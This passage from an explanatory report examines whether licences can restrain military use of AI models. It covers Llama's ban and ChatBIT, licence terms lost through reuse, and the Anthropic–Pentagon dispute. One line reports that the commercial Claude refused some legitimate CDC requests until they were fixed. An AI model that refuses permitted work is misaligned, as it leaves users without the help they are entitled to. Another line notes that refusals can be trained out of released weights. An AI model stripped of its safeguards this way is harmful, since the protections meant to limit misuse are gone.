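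- **BLOOM** is a language model that more than a thousand researchers trained on a French public supercomputer in 2022. It has a RAIL with thirteen forbidden uses, which include giving medical advice and predicting whether someone will commit a crime. Military use is not one of them.
- **Apertus**, which the two Swiss federal institutes of technology and the national supercomputing centre released in 2025, uses the Apache 2.0 licence. Anyone can use it for anything lawful, including weapons.
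- **OLMo** comes from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit to which the NSF pledged $75 million in 2025. It also uses Apache 2.0. The institute once released its training data under a licence that ruled out military weapons and military surveillance, but replaced it in 2024 with one that has no such terms.
- **GPT-NL** is a Dutch model that the economics ministry paid for. Its developers planned to license it to users under agreements instead of simply posting it for everyone. A ban on military use would be surprising, since one of the developers, TNO, also does research for the Dutch armed forces.

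Even BLOOM's developers, who wrote a list of forbidden uses, left military use off it, so there is no good test of a military ban on a publicly funded model. The closest substitute is a private company's model.

### What happened to Llama's ban

Meta, the owner of Facebook, lets anyone download its Llama models on certain conditions. Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3 forbids using it for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Earlier versions had similar terms.

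In November 2024, the Reuters report *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) described a paper in which six Chinese researchers adapted an early Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and answering military questions. Some of the researchers worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese military's leading research body, and the group hoped to extend the tool to planning and command decisions. In another paper, two researchers at a state aircraft company described using Llama 2 to train strategies for electronic warfare.

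ChatBIT is weak evidence of a military gain. Its developers added only 100,000 military dialogue records, a number that Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean". Pineau had an interest in playing the matter down, but the number is small. The researchers also did not disclose whether any soldier used the tool.

The case is much better evidence that the ban is weak. The researchers put their names on a paper describing a forbidden use, so they were apparently not worried about the licence. Meta called the use unauthorised and does not seem to have done anything more. It probably could not have done much, since an American company has little chance of persuading a Chinese court to stop a Chinese military institute. Meta learned of the breach only because the researchers published it. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confirms that the company cannot see what people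 put into a downloaded model or what comes out.

Days after the Reuters report, Meta opened Llama to American defence and security agencies and their contractors. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024) named Lockheed Martin, Anduril and Palantir among the partners. Scale AI was already adapting Llama to help plan operations and identify adversaries' weaknesses. Meta soon extended access to Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. By September 2025 it had also included France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, and NATO and EU institutions, according to Meta's *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025).

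The ban remained in the Llama 3 policy, and Meta considers other requests case by case. The rule now depends on which army is asking rather than on the use, much like the partner tests in American research security. The Chinese institutes used the model without permission. The ban probably had more effect on large American contractors, whose lawyers read licences, at least until Meta lifted it for them. If that is typical, a military ban restrains the armed forces of countries where the licensor could sue, but not their rivals.

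### How terms disappear when people reuse models

A military engineer may also get a model after others have modified and reposted it, perhaps without the original conditions. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced licences across 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, developers removed restrictive clauses by putting their own work under a permissive licence, which has few conditions.

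*Don't Trust the Label* (2026) followed longer chains, from a dataset to a model to an application. Of the 87,639 chains in which every item had a known licence, 32,901 (37.5%) lost at least one type of condition along the way. Permissive licences survived from start to finish 95.1% of the time, while no type of licence that imposed obligations survived more than 7% of the time. When a model had a licence written specially for AI, the application built on it had a permissive one in 77.9% of cases.

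Most of this is probably carelessness. *Don't Trust the Label* suggests that developers know how to publish permissive software and use the familiar label when they cannot meet an unfamiliar condition. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models on Hugging Face, found the same drift and inferred that the pull towards openness is stronger than the fear of lawsuits. None of these studies looked at military clauses separately, but there is no obvious reason such clauses would last longer.

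If each person who reuses the flood group's model has a one in three chance of dropping its ban on weapons, the ban has a (2/3)³, or about 30%, chance of surviving three rounds of reuse. Dropping the text does not cancel the group's rights, but the final user may not know about the ban, and the group may not recognise its own model by then. Lawyers also disagree about whether copyright protects model weights, since a training program produces them. If copyright does not protect them, the licence binds only people who agreed to it, so it would not bind an engineer who got the file from a third party without agreeing to the terms.

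Enforcement of use restrictions seems to be rare and to have little to do with armies. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* describes how Hugging Face removed models related to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in 2022 and 2023, citing the underlying project's licence in one decision. It is unclear who asked for the removal. Hugging Face could act because the model was on its own servers, but it could not remove a copy held by an army. In 2023, all ten large developers reviewed in Stanford Center for Research on Foundation Models' *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) published their rules on use, but only three disclosed how they enforced them. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) calls for tools to check whether users obey such rules. These tools might find an online service that breaks a ban, but they would not detect violations on a classified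 network.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier that sells directly to a defence ministry at least knows who the user is and can refuse to sell the next version. In 2026, Anthropic tested how much control this gives a supplier. The company is private and the disputed limits on use were unrelated to a research grant, but it had more bargaining power than almost any university.

The facts here come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

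That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called these concerns understandable but insisted that no vendor should have a veto over the military.

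On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, or the Pentagon would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He also raised the possibility of declaring Anthropic essential to national security and using the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company.

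Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws, and the results conflict:

- On 27 August the federal court in California ruled for Anthropic. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had no evidence that it would sabotage its model.
- On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to keep it from doing work that the Pentagon considered authorised. According to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, the Pentagon can therefore go on removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work.

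On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided whether to do so by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely.

Even a complete victory would not restore Anthropic's terms. The California judge stressed that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers, and ruled only against the punishment. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the split. The case also did not test whether a court would enforce the limits, because nobody alleged a breach.

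Anthropic might not have known about a breach, because it had no direct view of how the Pentagon used Claude. The judge described the limits as "purely contractual", and the company could not enforce them by technical means. The Pentagon complained that an Anthropic executive, in a comment to a software supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei assured officials that the company had no objection to that use, but the Pentagon still included the complaint in its case for the designation, so even asking questions carried a risk for the company.

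America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, which supports the government, argues that a vendor's power to withhold technology or set conditions on it can endanger operations even if the vendor intends no sabotage. An army that depends on one company's software in a war has good reason to worry. The worry is weaker where the supplier cannot reach the model after delivery, and the judge found that Anthropic could not alter Claude or shut it down on military systems. There is still the question of who should set limits on weapons, and many people who dislike autonomous weapons would still prefer an elected government to a company.

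Contractual limits seem to matter to an army that obeys the law. The Pentagon would have had little reason to fight over two clauses if it could have ignored them, though this evidence is imperfect because Hegseth also treated the dispute as a matter of principle. Anthropic kept its product from being sold on terms it rejected, and the government did not carry out its threat to compel the company. But by the company's estimate, which the government did not rebut, the government's measures against it could have cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 if the California court had not blocked them.

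### What a public funder could copy

A public funder would find it hard to copy Anthropic's position. The NSF is part of the government it would have to defy, and the president's order went to every federal agency. A private American university could refuse and might win a similar free-speech case, but it probably depends on federal grants for much of its research. A group that has already published its model's weights can no longer withhold them.

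The obstacles also differ with the army that the group wants to restrain:

| Obstacle | The group's own government | A rival's army |
|---|---|---|
| Right to sue | Often for compensation only | Little use without a willing court |
| Detecting the use | Sometimes possible through contractors, journalists or lawsuits | Mostly when its researchers publish |
| Overriding the terms | By law, pressure or a change of supplier | Hardly necessary, since it can ignore them |

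Limits built into a model take effect without a lawsuit. In 2025, for example, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. But an engineer who has a model's weights can remove such refusals with a little further training.

A research council could better enforce limits on military use by keeping a model on its own servers and giving users accounts. It would then know who they were, could look for signs of military work and could close an account, as OpenAI and Anthropic can with customers of their commercial services. But civilian researchers could no longer examine the model's internal workings, or run it on private data such as hospital records without sending the data to the council. These drawbacks would be hard to justify for a flood detector, because an army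 could train a substitute fairly cheaply. The approach makes more sense for a large model that few others could build, but a government that wanted such a model for its own forces could ask the council for an account.
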